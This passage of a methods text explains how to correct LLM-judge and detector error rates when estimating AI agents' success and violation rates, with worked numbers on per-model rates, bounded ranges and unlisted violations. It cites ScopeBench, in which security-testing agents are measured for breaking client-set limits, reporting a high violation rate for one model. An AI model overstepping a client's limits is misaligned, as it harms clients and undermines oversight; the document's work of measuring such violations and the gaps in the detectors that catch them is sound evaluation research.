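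A shared correction, which applies the same error rates to every model, can rank the wrong model higher. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, r − f was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. On these questions, a shared correction ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish r − f for each model, and how much it differs between models, before anyone relies on a corrected comparison.

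Error rates can also shift between two samples from the same benchmark. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that look for security flaws respect the limits that a client sets. An agent could find the secret code in each task only by breaking those limits, so submitting the code proved a violation. A judge reviewed the remaining runs. It wrongly flagged 34.6% of the acceptable runs in the first calibration set, but 9.5% in a fresh sample from the actual test. The first set contained only 26 acceptable runs, and most of the judge's false flags there were on runs that the human annotators had disagreed about.

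Caldwell and colleagues used the fresh sample. For six of the eight models, the judge had flagged less than 34.6% of the runs it reviewed, so a correction using the first set's error rates would have given a negative number of hidden violations. The published results include violation rates before and after the correction. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 65.6% before and 61.9% after.

Measuring a detector's error rates separately for each group avoids the bias of applying the same rates to every group, but it makes the corrected estimates less certain. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting with separate rates reduced the measured difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

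### Reporting a range

Ameur and colleagues recommend that people label a random sample of each agent's runs whenever the budget allows. The sample can include more of the suspicious runs, as in stratified sampling, if evaluators fix each run's chance of selection in advance. Evaluators also shouldn't stop labeling as soon as the result looks clear, unless they use a method designed for repeated checks. When ordinary 95% ranges were recalculated after every run, they contained the true value every time in only 54% of simulations.

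If some kinds of run have no labels, Ameur and colleagues propose reporting a range. In their example, 20% of runs are of kinds without labels, and successes among the other runs make up 44.5% of all runs. The true success rate then lies between 44.5%, if all the runs in that 20% failed, and 64.5%, if they all succeeded. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short runs to the 20%, which were long runs, gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is outside the range. They rank one agent above another only if the two agents' ranges don't overlap.

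Such a range doesn't overstate what is known, but it is often too wide for rare violations. If 20% of outputs lack calibration data, the range is 20 percentage points wide, which is useless when the true rate is near 1%. Measuring error rates separately for many kinds of run doesn't easily solve this. With 48 kinds and 4,800 calibration labels, about a fifth of the runs still belonged to kinds with too few labels, and the average error was 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of the runs in question reduced the average error to about 2 points.

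Unlisted violations cause the same problem if the calibration set leaves them out. The detector in the earlier example catches 90% of 700 listed violations and 5% of 300 unlisted ones, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 744 of 100,000 outputs. Evaluators who measured recall only on listed kinds would calculate a violation rate of (0.744 − 0.1)/(90 − 0.1), or 0.72%, when the true rate is 1%. The correction accounts for false flags and missed listed violations, but it still leaves out nearly all the unlisted ones.

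A range can allow for this too. If evaluators assume that listed kinds make up at least 60% of violations, and that the detector may catch none of the others, overall recall lies between 54% and 90%, and the estimated violation rate between 0.7% and 1.2%. The calibration set can't show whether the 60% is right, but a random sample of current outputs can help. Among 2,000 such outputs, people would find about six unlisted violations that the detector missed, if they recognised them. If they label strictly by a specification that doesn't mention these kinds, they will mark all six as acceptable, and prediction-powered inference will be just as wrong as the Rogan–Gladen correction.
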